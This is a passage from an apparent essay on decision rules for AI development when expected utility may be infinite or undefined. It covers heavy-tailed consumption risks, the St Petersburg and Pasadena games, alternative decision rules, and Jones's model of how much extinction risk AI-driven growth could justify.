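| 0.5 | +∞ | above 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 1 | mean of Y | none |
| 2 | −∞ | below 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 3 | −∞ | below 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Geweke called the existence of expected utility "fragile", and the jump at γ = 1 shows why. In this model, a person with a γ of 0.99 would rate the future infinitely good and a person with a γ of 1.01 would rate it infinitely bad, even though the two would agree about almost every ordinary choice. For a hundredfold rise in consumption, the shifted utility function gives 4.71 for the first person and 4.50 for the second.

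The shape of the distribution matters as much as γ. Ñíguez and colleagues replace the Student-t with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which makes expected utility finite for every γ. They applied it to 50 years of monthly data on US consumption. Their density allows for more extreme months than a normal curve, but in the far tail the normal density shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so the tails are thin by Weitzman's definition. Whether expected utility exists therefore depends on which shape we assume for events far more extreme than any in those 50 years.

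### Power laws in consumption

Power-law tails in consumption itself are lighter than the tails in Weitzman's model, and they leave more room for a finite answer. Suppose that the chance of consumption above x falls as x^(−a), and that the chance of consumption below 1/x falls as x^(−b). Utility rises as C^(1−γ) in the upper tail when γ is below 1, so its average is finite if 1−γ is less than a. In the lower tail, the loss grows as (1/C)^(γ−1) when γ is above 1, and its average is finite if γ−1 is less than b. Expected utility therefore exists when

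1 − a < γ < 1 + b.

As the tails become heavier, a and b fall and the range narrows. In the limit, where Y has a Student-t distribution, the range contains only γ = 1.

The upper end of the range matches a result of Nordhaus, who used a power-law lower tail to show that heavy tails alone do not imply an infinite loss. The lower end matters for AI. If a permanent growth rate has the exponential tail described earlier, with a spread of 2 percentage points, a is 1 after 50 years, and expected utility in the upper tail is finite for any γ above zero. After 200 years a is 0.25, and it is finite only for γ above 0.75. So a person with γ = 0.5 and unchanged beliefs about growth could put a finite value on the next 50 years and an infinite value on the year 200 years from now.

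### Infinity minus infinity

Expected value is the average gain minus the average loss. A heavy enough tail can make either average infinite, as the table shows. If only the average gain is infinite, the expected value is plus infinity, and if only the average loss is infinite, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the expected value does not exist.

| | Losses have a limit | Losses have no limit |
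|---|---|---|
| Gains have a limit | finite | −∞ possible |
| Gains have no limit | +∞ possible | undefined possible |

CRRA utility is unbounded both above and below only at γ = 1, where it is logarithmic, so expected utility can be undefined only there. In Weitzman's model, logarithmic utility has no expected value if people have seen only one study and start from a prior proportional to 1/s, because n + k is then 2. With a second study, the expected value exists.

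Other welfare measures are more exposed. If welfare is the sum of what happens in every life, it is unbounded in both directions when there is no limit to the number of lives or to how good or bad they can be. Suppose that gains of size w have density 0.10/w² and losses of size w have density 0.01/w², for w above 1. There is then a 10 percent chance of a gain, a 1 percent chance of a loss, and an 89 percent chance of no change.

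Multiplying each density by w gives 0.10/w and 0.01/w, whose integrals grow without limit. Cutting the gains off at A and the losses at B leaves a finite expected value:

0.10 × ln A − 0.01 × ln B.

| Largest gain (A) | Largest loss (B) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10³ | +0.62 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | +1.24 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | +0.46 |
| 10³ | 10³⁰ | 0 |
| 10³ | 10⁴⁰ | −0.23 |

Gains are ten times as likely as losses of the same size in every row, so the cutoffs alone decide the sign. (These figures treat anything beyond a cutoff as no change. Moving it to the cutoff instead adds 0.09 to every row and leaves the last one negative.)

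Letting the same cutoff grow on both sides assumes that the best possible outcome is as far from the present as the worst, which nothing guarantees. Other choices give other answers. As the cutoff for benefits, A, grows, the total rises to plus infinity if the cutoff for harms, B, is always A^9, stays at zero if B is A^10, and falls to minus infinity if B is A^11.

Nordhaus proposes a practical test of how much a tail matters. A city deciding how far to build from a fault line might plan first for the earthquake that comes once in a hundred years, then for the one that comes once in a thousand, then for still rarer ones. If the recommended distance stops changing much, the city can stop considering rarer earthquakes. Under the dismal theorem, the distance keeps increasing. When both tails are this heavy, even the direction in which the recommendation changes depends on how quickly the planner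 includes rarer outcomes in each tail.

Ikefuji and colleagues prove that expected utility is finite for every distribution only if utility is bounded. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* therefore proposes utility functions with a floor and a ceiling. It also notes that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. The alternatives are to restrict the distributions or replace the decision rule.

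### Heavy tails with finite averages

Many heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean, so the expected value over two such tails is well defined, but it can still be almost useless as a guide. Suppose the chance of a gain above w is 0.10 × w^(−2), so that the average gain is 0.20, and the chance of a loss above w is 0.01 × w^(−α).

| α for losses | Average loss | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
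| 1.10 | 0.11 | +0.09 |
| 1.05 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.81 |

A change of 0.05 in the exponent reverses the sign of the expected value. Estimates of real tails are far less precise than that. Nordhaus estimated the exponent for collapses in national output, using 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For all falls of more than about 15 percent, he found an exponent of 4.22, with a standard error of 0.16. For falls of more than 70 percent, he found 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. He warns that the true errors are larger because the periods overlap.

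He concluded that these tails are too thin to support the dismal theorem, since γ would have to be about 4 or more. The records cover wars and collapses in commodity prices but no global catastrophe or explosive growth, so both exponents for AI would have to come from judgement.

Raising the stakes on both sides can also change a decision, even without heavy tails. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) find in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* that if the disutility of large losses outgrows the utility of large gains, any gamble with some chance of loss becomes unacceptable once its outcomes are all multiplied by a large enough number. For example, the utility function 1 − e^(−w) has a ceiling but no floor. Under this function, a gamble with a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1 has an expected utility of 0.97. Multiplying both outcomes by five lowers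 the expected utility to −0.48, because the utility of the gain was already close to the ceiling.

Herdegen and colleagues also question whether gains should offset losses at all, since the two occur in different futures. A bank's depositors bear part of the loss if it fails but have no direct share of its surplus if it prospers. AI is a fairly close parallel, because people killed by a catastrophe would get nothing from the wealth AI might otherwise have created, although they might willingly have taken the risk beforehand. Expected utility is based only on the preferences people have before the outcome is known.

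### Extinction as a finite loss

Economic models can represent human extinction as zero consumption or as death, with very different results. Millner notes that with zero consumption and γ of 1 or more, any positive probability of extinction makes expected welfare minus infinity. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. He imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the zero-consumption assumption, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad, as health economists treat an individual death.

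Weitzman's floor limits the expected loss by assigning all the probability below consumption level D to a single outcome, in which the loss equals the utility of present life. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, that loss is 1,000 units. A 1 percent chance of ending below the floor therefore adds 10 units to the expected loss, and the expected loss cannot exceed 1,000 units, however heavy the lower tail.

The floor does not change the upper tail. When γ is below 1 and log consumption follows a Student-t distribution, expected utility with the floor is plus infinity. It stays infinite even if AI adds a separate 99 percent chance of extinction, because 1 percent of infinity is still infinite. In expected utility, an unbounded upside with a heavy enough tail therefore outweighs any extinction risk below 100 percent.

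The infinite upside outweighs the losses only because it includes enormous gains. In the example with gains of density 0.10/w², replacing the tail of losses with a 1 percent chance of extinction, counted as a loss of 1,000, makes expected welfare 0.10 × ln A − 10, where A is the upper limit on gains. If A is a million, expected welfare is −8.6. It becomes positive only when A exceeds about 3 × 10⁴³. If physics limits gains to less than that, treating the upside as infinite leads to the wrong choice.

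The argument also depends on the future without AI having a finite value. That future may have the same heavy upper tail, because in Weitzman's model the tail comes from uncertainty alone and doesn't require new technology. Extinction would then destroy something of infinite expected value. Subtracting the value of the future without AI from the value of the future with AI would again give infinity minus infinity, even though extinction is assigned a value of zero.

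Millner shows that social welfare can be unbounded below even when every individual's utility is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. For example, suppose half the population counts extinction as a loss of 2 units, a quarter as a loss of 4, an eighth as a loss of 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average loss. In an infinite population, the average would be infinite even though each person's loss is finite. With eight billion people, there are about 33 groups and the average is about 33, but the last group, roughly one person, affects it as much as the first four billion people do. To avoid giving one person so much weight, a society has to limit how much anyone's loss can count.

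### Outcomes worse than extinction

Weitzman's floor also implies that nothing is worse than death. This is reasonable for a famine that nobody survives, but less reasonable for a world where people live in misery and cannot escape. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which includes survival in a "drastically inferior state" from which civilisation cannot recover. Such a state might still be better than extinction, though "robotic enslavement", which is on Nordhaus's list of exotic tail events, might not be.

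Even a bounded outcome of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose a year of present life is worth 1, a year of extinction 0, and a year in a permanent bad state −9. Relative to the present, extinction loses 1 unit a year and the bad state loses 10. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the bad state then carries the same expected loss as a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction, and a model that includes only the extinction risk understates their combined expected loss by half.

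If such outcomes have no limit, they restore the lower tail that valuing extinction at zero had removed. If gains have a ceiling, a heavy enough tail of suffering then makes expected welfare minus infinity, however good the likely outcomes are. If gains have no ceiling either, expected welfare can be undefined. Low consumption alone could hardly make suffering unlimited, because people with almost nothing would die. Instead, there would have to be no limit on the number of victims, the intensity of their suffering or how long it lasts. Physical limits on matter and energy apply to suffering as well as to wealth, so both extremes are presumably finite. But the cutoff example still applies, because nobody knows how the two limits compare.

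Which outcomes count as worse than extinction also depends on how one values the existence of additional people. Millner recommends critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's utility before summing. A life adds to the total only if its utility exceeds that level. This reduces the loss from catastrophes that leave fewer people alive. It also means that a large population whose lives are worth living, but fall below the critical level, counts as worse than no population at all. If the critical level were zero, that population would count as better than none.

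### Scenarios in place of tails

Economic models of AI generally avoid two continuous heavy tails by working with a few discrete scenarios. Work on AI that does use heavy-tailed distributions may apply them only to losses, as in insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI incidents seem to be becoming rarer per use while the worst of them become more costly. It contrasts a 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false claims by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. It warns that rare and severe events could come to dominate expected losses unless much effort goes into controlling extreme risks. An insurer can reasonably leave out the upper tail because it pays for its customers' losses and does not share in their gains, but a government deciding whether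 to allow a technology has to consider both tails.

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers both extreme benefits and extreme harms. Its best scenario is a fully automated economy run by AI that shares human goals. In other scenarios, humanity dies out as soon as AI takes over, or dies out later because a lingering risk is realised or the AI learns something new or gains a new ability. Each scenario has a probability and a level of welfare, so the expected value is a sum of a few terms, and it exists if every scenario has finite welfare.

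Discrete scenarios work well for extinction, which is a single outcome, but less well for the benefits, where one growth path stands in for a wide range of possibilities. Suppose that fully automated growth is equally likely to be 20 or 30 percent a year for 50 years, and a modeller replaces this with 25 percent. Consumption on the middle path is 268,000 times today's, while the average over the two possibilities is about 1,650,000 times. With γ = 2 the substitution makes almost no difference, because utility in every case is within 0.00005 of its ceiling. With γ = 0.5 the middle path gives a utility of 1,034, while the true expected value is 1,954. A modeller who believes that utility has no ceiling therefore needs to model the whole upper tail rather than one representative path.

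## Rules for choosing when expected value is infinite or undefined

Philosophers usually study infinite and undefined expected values through two coin games. In both, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the prize depends on the number of tosses, n. The prizes are amounts of utility rather than money, so the games are unaffected by how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer.

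The St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, pays 2^n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). It uses the same coin tosses, but pays 2^n/n when n is odd and costs the player 2^n/n when n is even. Each payoff's contribution to expected value is the payoff multiplied by its probability.

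| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg prize | Contribution | Pasadena prize | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The St Petersburg game has one heavy tail, a power law with α = 1. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although the player has a three in four chance of winning 4 or less. Almost all the expected value comes from prizes so unlikely that nobody will ever win them. If the bank can pay no more than 2^20, about a million, the expected value is 21. Raising the limit to about a trillion increases it only to 41.

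The Pasadena game has two heavy tails. Its gains contribute 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which is infinite, and the total contribution of its losses is infinite too. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives ln 2, or about 0.69, but repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives half that. Any total can be reached by adding gains until the sum passes the target, then losses until it drops below, and repeating. Nover and Hájek imagine writing the prizes on cards, dropping them and picking them up in a new order, which can change the sum even though the game is the same.

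*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) criticizes *Vexing expectations*, arguing that decision theory should be sensitive to order. But the possible futures of AI, unlike coin tosses, have no natural order. The usual axioms of rational choice don't supply the missing value either. Hajek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the two games are consistent with those axioms.

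### A small chance is enough

People cannot ignore these games, because any chance of playing one, however small, makes an option's expected value infinite or undefined too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes an example by Hájek and Michael Smithson in which a diner who gives the Pasadena game a tiny probability cannot use expected utility to choose between pizza and Chinese food.

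Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, reaches the same difficulty from less artificial assumptions. He supposes that life may spread into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and that each cluster can die out or found another. If founding another is at least as likely as dying out, the expected total number of years of life across all clusters is infinite. Those years may be good or bad on average, so total welfare has two heavy tails. Wilkinson approximates its density with a/(b + |v|^1.5), where v is total welfare and a and b are positive constants. This distribution has no expected value.

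Physics may rule out unlimited expansion. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows that it does, and that any probability above zero that it doesn't leaves the total undefined. This reply works only if a rational person has to take every such probability into account, which some of the rules below do not require.

### A stylised choice

A simple choice between "develop" and "do not develop" shows how the rules differ. Not developing AI has a welfare of 0 for certain. Developing it brings a 10 percent chance of a gain, with density 0.10/w² for gains of size w above 1. The harm takes one of two forms, both from the previous section:

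- **Open-ended harm:** a 1 percent chance of a loss, with density 0.01/w². The expected value of developing AI is undefined.
- **Extinction:** a 1 percent chance of losing exactly 1,000. The expected value of developing AI is plus infinity.

We can test whether a rule treats the two tails alike by replacing every gain in both options with an equal loss, and every loss with an equal gain. An even-handed rule will always reverse its ranking.

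### Comparing options state by state

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory never gives an option a value of its own. It takes the difference between two options in each possible state of the world and averages the differences:

RE(A, B) = Σ pᵢ × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. Option A is better if the result is positive. For example, the Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on every sequence of tosses. Neither game has an expected value, but the difference between them is 1 in every state, so Altadena is better by 1.

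The theory passes the swapping test, since reversing all the outcomes reverses every difference. But it cannot settle the choice when the harm is open-ended, because subtracting 0 from each outcome of developing AI leaves the same undefined sum. When the harm is extinction, the average difference is plus infinity, which favours developing AI. The theory is most useful for comparing two ways of developing AI with the same long-run prospects when one also brings a definite benefit now.

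Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, notes that even this comparison works only when the two options' outcomes match up state by state. If the Altadena and Pasadena games use separate coins, a huge loss in one can coincide with a small gain in the other, and the average difference is undefined again. Two AI policies would lead to different histories, so their outcomes would seldom match up this way. Meacham instead pairs outcomes by rank, comparing the worst tenth of one option's outcomes with the worst tenth of the other's, and so on up to the best. Altadena then ranks above Pasadena whether the games share a coin or use separate ones.

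Pairing outcomes by rank does not help when an option changes the chance of survival, as most of the interesting choices about AI do. Wilkinson considers policies that make humanity more likely to reach a future whose value has two heavy tails. Even when outcomes are paired by rank, the average difference between such a policy and doing nothing is undefined.

### Long-run averages

Kenny Easwaran proposes valuing a gamble by what it would pay on average over many plays. A gamble has a weak expectation of V if, with enough plays, the average payoff is almost certain to be as close to V as we like. The weak expectation of the Pasadena game is ln 2, the same value we get by adding its terms in the order of the tosses, which gives a principled reason for using that order. Swapping gains and losses changes only the sign of V, so the rule treats both tails the same way.

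The average settles only if extreme results are rare enough, which roughly means that the chance of a single play exceeding n must shrink faster than 1/n. The Pasadena game just meets this condition, but Paul Bartha proves in *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016) that some very similar games have no weak expectation. The stylised choice has none either, because its tails shrink exactly as 1/n. With open-ended harm, the average of n plays drifts upwards by about 0.09 × ln n and never settles. This drift is at most a weak reason to develop AI, because raising the average by 1 takes about 67,000 times as many plays.

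Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that even when a long-run average (the weak expectation) exists, it can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. The original game shows how many plays the average can take to settle. After a million plays, there is still about a 6 percent chance that one of them has paid or cost more than a million. That one play would move the average by more than 1, which is more than the supposed value of the game.

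### Cutting both tails at equal probability

Wilkinson proposes removing the best and worst outcomes, a share of probability ε from each end of the distribution, and averaging the rest. If this average approaches a limit as ε shrinks towards zero, that limit is the option's value. To compare options that have no finite value, Wilkinson pairs their outcomes by rank, as Meacham does, and averages the differences before letting ε shrink.

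With open-ended harm, the cut falls at 0.10/ε for gains and 0.01/ε for losses. The truncated value of developing AI is therefore

0.10 × ln(0.10/ε) − 0.01 × ln(0.01/ε).

This is 0.44 when ε is one in a thousand and 1.06 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The rule favours developing AI. It also does so when the harm is extinction, because the infinite gains eventually outweigh any finite loss.

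The rule cuts equal probability from each tail. Since gains are ten times as likely as losses, the largest gain that counts is always ten times the largest loss. Any fixed ratio between the two cuts would lead to the same verdict here, because a gain of any size is more likely than a loss of the same size. The ratio decides the sign when gains and losses are equally likely. If both had density 0.10/w², equal cuts would value the gamble at 0, but cutting twice as much probability from the losses as from the gains would value it at +0.07, and doing the opposite would value it at −0.07. Wilkinson defends equal cuts on the grounds that only they value every symmetric gamble at its centre, which gives anyone who finds that result obvious a reason to use them.

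Suppose the future has heavy tails with or without AI, and extreme gains are more likely than extreme losses either way. Suppose also that AI would bring a definite, finite benefit but add a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Under the rule, AI is then unacceptable however large the benefit is, because even a tiny reduction in the probability of an infinitely valuable future outweighs any finite gain. But if AI also raised the density of gains from 0.10/w² to 0.11/w², an extinction risk of up to 10 percent would be acceptable. The result depends on how AI changes the far tails, and there is almost no evidence about that.

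Wilkinson acknowledges another drawback of his rule. It violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same chance of a third should not change which is better. He notes that any rule that keeps independence for gambles like these must give up some other very plausible condition.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The rules so far are meant to stay close to expected value, and when the loss from extinction is finite, they follow or nearly follow what an infinite expected value implies. The naturalist Buffon rejected that kind of conclusion in 1777. He argued that people should disregard events with a probability below about one in 10,000. His evidence was that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within 24 hours, although mortality tables put the chance at about one in 10,190.

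Such a rule passes the swapping test if it is applied equally to both tails. It is the previous rule with ε held fixed. But the option it selects depends on the threshold. The table shows the extinction version of the choice, with the gains in the discarded tail treated as no change.

| Probabilities ignored below | Largest gain counted | Extinction counted | Expected welfare of developing |
|---|---|---|---|
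| 2% | 5 | no | +0.2 |
| 0.01% (Buffon) | 1,000 | yes | −9.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁹ | yes | −7.9 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁹ | yes | +1.3 |

A person who ignores probabilities as low as 1 percent develops AI because they disregard the 1 percent risk of extinction. A person who takes even extremely small probabilities into account also develops it, because of gains with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. Anyone whose threshold lies in between counts the risk but not those gains, and declines. The width of this middle range gives some support for declining, but only if extinction counts as a single outcome. If it is divided into 200 equally likely causes, each has a probability of 0.005 percent, which is below Buffon's threshold, and so would be ignored.

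A rule of ignoring very small probabilities also runs into difficulty with a shuffled pack of cards. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each possible order has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of them is certain to occur. Nicholas Smith's modern version of the rule lets the threshold vary from one decision to another, so that people don't end up ignoring half a million one-in-a-million events at once. He argues that no norm can demand infinite precision, so people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Someone who chose not to ignore them could still stake everything on the St Petersburg game.

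Lara Buchak would shrink the weight of small probabilities gradually. One version of her theory squares the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome before using it in the sum. A 1 percent chance of gaining 1,000 then counts as 0.1 instead of 10. A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is a 99 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Squaring 0.99 gives about 0.98, so this gamble counts as −19.9 instead of −10. Buchak's theory with this weighting therefore fails the swapping test. In the extinction version of the choice, the infinite tail of gains is worth only 0.02, and the answer is clearly not to develop. Larger prizes can make the value infinite again, so Buchak also has to disregard the smallest probabilities.

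### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of welfare, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone accepts that a dominated option is worse. The principle doesn't use averages, so it still works when they are infinite, and swapping gains with losses always reverses its ranking. But it seldom applies. Compared with not developing AI, developing it is more likely to bring a welfare of at least 10 but less likely to bring at least 0, so neither option dominates.

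Christian Tarsney proposes dominance as a complete replacement for expected value. His argument relies on background uncertainty. The total value of the world depends on many things that a decision does not affect, and adding the uncertainty about them to both options can make one option dominate the other when neither did before.

On its own, a coin toss that wins 2 or loses 1 does not dominate refusing, because it might lose. Adding an independent background quantity can change this. Suppose that quantity follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose two tails are power laws with α = 1, and has spread s, meaning that half the probability lies within s of the centre. Accepting the toss then dominates refusing whenever s is at least 2. If the toss wins only 1.1 instead of 2, s has to be at least 11.

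With enough background uncertainty, dominance agrees with expected value about modest gambles, but only if the background has heavy tails. Far into the lower tail of a normal curve, a loss of 1 multiplies the chance of ending below a given level by an enormous factor, which the chance of winning 2 cannot offset. A power law is so flat at that distance that the same loss multiplies the chance by a factor close to 1.

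Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty does not always favor an option with infinite expected value. In the extinction version of the choice, developing AI dominates only if the Cauchy background has a spread of at least about 10⁴³. With a smaller spread, neither option dominates. If the harm is open-ended, developing AI does not dominate at any spread, because it always makes the very worst totals more likely. The background acts as a cutoff based on a person's actual uncertainty, so it is less arbitrary than Buffon's cutoff. But people would have to agree on how uncertain they are about the value of everything else.

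Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to call a choice undefined whenever neither option dominates. He prefers to use dominance only when expected values fail. They fail in the stylised choice, but dominance usually doesn't settle that choice either. On Tarsney's view, a person may then choose either option, which is little help to a government that must decide.

### Maximin and strong precaution

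Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes and ignores everything else, including probabilities and any evidence about the upper tail. In both versions of the stylised choice, the worst outcome of developing AI is below 0, so maximin rejects development. Multiplying every gain by a trillion would not change this result, nor would cutting the risk of extinction to one in a trillion. Strong versions of the precautionary principle similarly forbid an activity, however large its possible benefits, until its supporters have shown that it will not cause a catastrophe.

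Maximin is also less cautious than it appears, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If a pandemic could destroy humanity in a world without AI, the worst outcome is extinction with or without AI, so maximin ranks the two options equally. It would do so even if AI reduced the overall chance of extinction from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Defenders of the maximin rule do not recommend it for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suitable when people have good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later adapted these conditions to environmental precaution and added that the threats must be realistic. AI plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but it is much more doubtful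 that people would care little about the gains. The gains might add almost nothing for someone whose utility is close to its ceiling, but they could be worth a great deal to someone who expects to be cured of a fatal disease.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators, because it can easily leave people worse off. He sees four situations in which it might be attractive:

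- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- It is unlikely, but so bad that the expected loss still justifies preventing it.
- The probability distribution has a heavy tail of very bad outcomes.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

In the first two situations, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may already favour eliminating the danger, so maximin adds little. The situations that fit AI are the heavy tail and the missing probabilities. Sunstein warns that eliminating the danger in these situations may be very costly or may sacrifice very large gains. He observes that a technology may offer "miracles", which are a mirror image of the worst cases. Deciding whether maximin suits AI therefore requires an estimate of the upper tail, which maximin leaves out.

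A milder form of precaution keeps expected utility but requires including the catastrophic tail. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, defends Weitzman's approach to climate change this way. He argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to describe uncertainty honestly and to consider the harm that would follow if they were wrong, and that those who leave out or play down catastrophic risks probably fail in that duty. He concedes that the approach still needs a value for civilisation.

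The duty of honesty is as good a reason to include the upper tail as the lower one, because an adviser who described only the dangers of AI would misstate the uncertainty as much as one who described only the benefits. The duty to consider the harm from mistakes can justify more caution about extinction, but it also requires some estimate of what people would lose by going without AI.

### A gamble that may end the series

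People often defend expected value by pointing to the long run. An insurer that accepts many independent risks can be fairly sure of earning close to the average. Weak expectations extend this defence to gambles that have no ordinary expected value. But the defence depends on the player being able to keep playing after a loss, and extinction makes that impossible. A civilisation that takes a 1 percent risk of extinction 100 times has a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. After 1,000 times, the chance is 0.004 percent, so the civilisation will almost certainly die out before it can get the long-run average of its gambles.

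A defender of weak expectations can reply that the repetition is only hypothetical, and that one could imagine a million separate civilisations, each deciding once, and average their outcomes. If the average exists, this calculation is valid and might guide someone who cared equally about every civilisation. But the members of any one civilisation cannot recover their losses from the others, so they need a further reason to treat an average over imaginary worlds as the value of their only attempt.

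Decision theorists can derive ordinary expected utility from axioms about single choices, so justifying it does not require repeated gambles. But those axioms rule out infinite expected utility, so they cannot support a rule for gambles like the St Petersburg game. Equal cutting rests on a judgement about symmetric gambles, and dominance rests on a comparison of probabilities. Neither requires the gamble to be repeated, so both can apply to a decision that humanity makes once.

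Taleb (2020) writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that decision theory is about "getting out of trouble and ensuring survival". This view gives a strong reason to reject a policy of accepting every 1 percent risk of extinction that comes with a large enough benefit. It gives a weaker reason to reject a single such risk, which humanity would survive 99 times in 100, especially if refusing has its own dangers. How much this view matters for AI therefore depends largely on whether development is one gamble or many. If each new generation of systems carried a fresh 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving 20 generations would be 82 percent. A government that judged each step separately might accept a total risk that it would have refused at the outset.

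## How much extinction risk unlimited consumption could justify

When utility has a ceiling and extinction counts as a finite loss, every outcome has a finite value. Society can then rank its options by expected utility without a special rule for infinities. It can also calculate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting if AI could give everyone unlimited consumption.

### The share of the ceiling not yet reached

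Suppose AI would make consumption infinite with probability 1 − δ and kill everyone with probability δ. Without AI, consumption stays where it is. Death counts as zero, so the expected utility of developing AI is (1 − δ) times the ceiling, or bound, on utility. Developing it is better if this exceeds present utility, u(now). The two are equal at the extinction-risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − u(now)/bound.

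The right-hand side is the share of the maximum possible utility that people have not yet reached. If life today provides 90 percent of that maximum, no amount of consumption can justify an extinction risk above 10 percent.

Certain infinite consumption is at least as good as any gamble over levels of consumption. The highest extinction risk that it would justify is therefore the most that any such gamble could justify, even one with an upper tail so heavy that average consumption is infinite. A ceiling on utility thus limits the justifiable risk without any assumption about the shape of the upper tail.

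For CRRA utility with γ above 1, present utility is v, the value of a life-year, and the bound is v + 1/(γ−1). The cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v).

Jones puts v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at 6. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are around $10 million for a 40-year-old American, who might live another 40 years. That works out to $250,000 a year, roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000. Weitzman's rougher figure implies a v of 2.5.

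| Value of a life-year (years of consumption) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| 6 | 25% | 14% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

For a given γ above 1, extra consumption can add at most 1/(γ−1) to utility, while v measures what people risk losing to get it. A higher value of life therefore lowers the cutoff. When γ is 1 or less, the gain in utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction.

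### Accepting a risk every year

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions it should stop. In one of his two models, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a hazard rate h of extinction. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher level of consumption for ever. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gains and losses equally, so they drop out. Society chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

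e^(−hT) × U(e^(gT)).

Running the AI for slightly longer brings extra growth of g and an extra chance h of losing everything. Let V(C) be the value of a life-year at consumption C. The extra time is worthwhile as long as

h × V(C) < g.

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so V(C) rises until it reaches g/h, and then society should stop.

Jones sets g at 10 percent and tries yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he describes as "completely made up". At 1 percent, society should continue until a life-year is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. With logarithmic utility, V(C) = 6 + ln C, so ln C has to reach 4. Consumption rises to 55 times its present level, which takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or one in three. (Average income in the United States is around 50 times that of the poorest countries.)

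With γ = 2, V(C) = 7C − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times its present level. Society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, when consumption is 1.27 times its present level and the total risk is 2 percent.

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/h is 5. A life-year is already worth more than that, so society should not start. This holds for any γ, because the decision to start depends only on what life is worth today, and γ affects how quickly that value rises afterward. Society should start only if the yearly risk is below one sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 percent.

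| Yearly risk | γ = 1: final consumption | γ = 1: total risk | γ = 2: final consumption | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 1.9 | 9.5% | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 55 | 33% | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.2 million | 50% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 61% | 14 | 2.6% |

With logarithmic utility, making AI safer increases the total extinction risk that society should accept. When the yearly risk is lower, it is worth running the AI for so much longer that the total risk rises, approaching a limit of 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total does not exceed 5.4 percent at any yearly risk.

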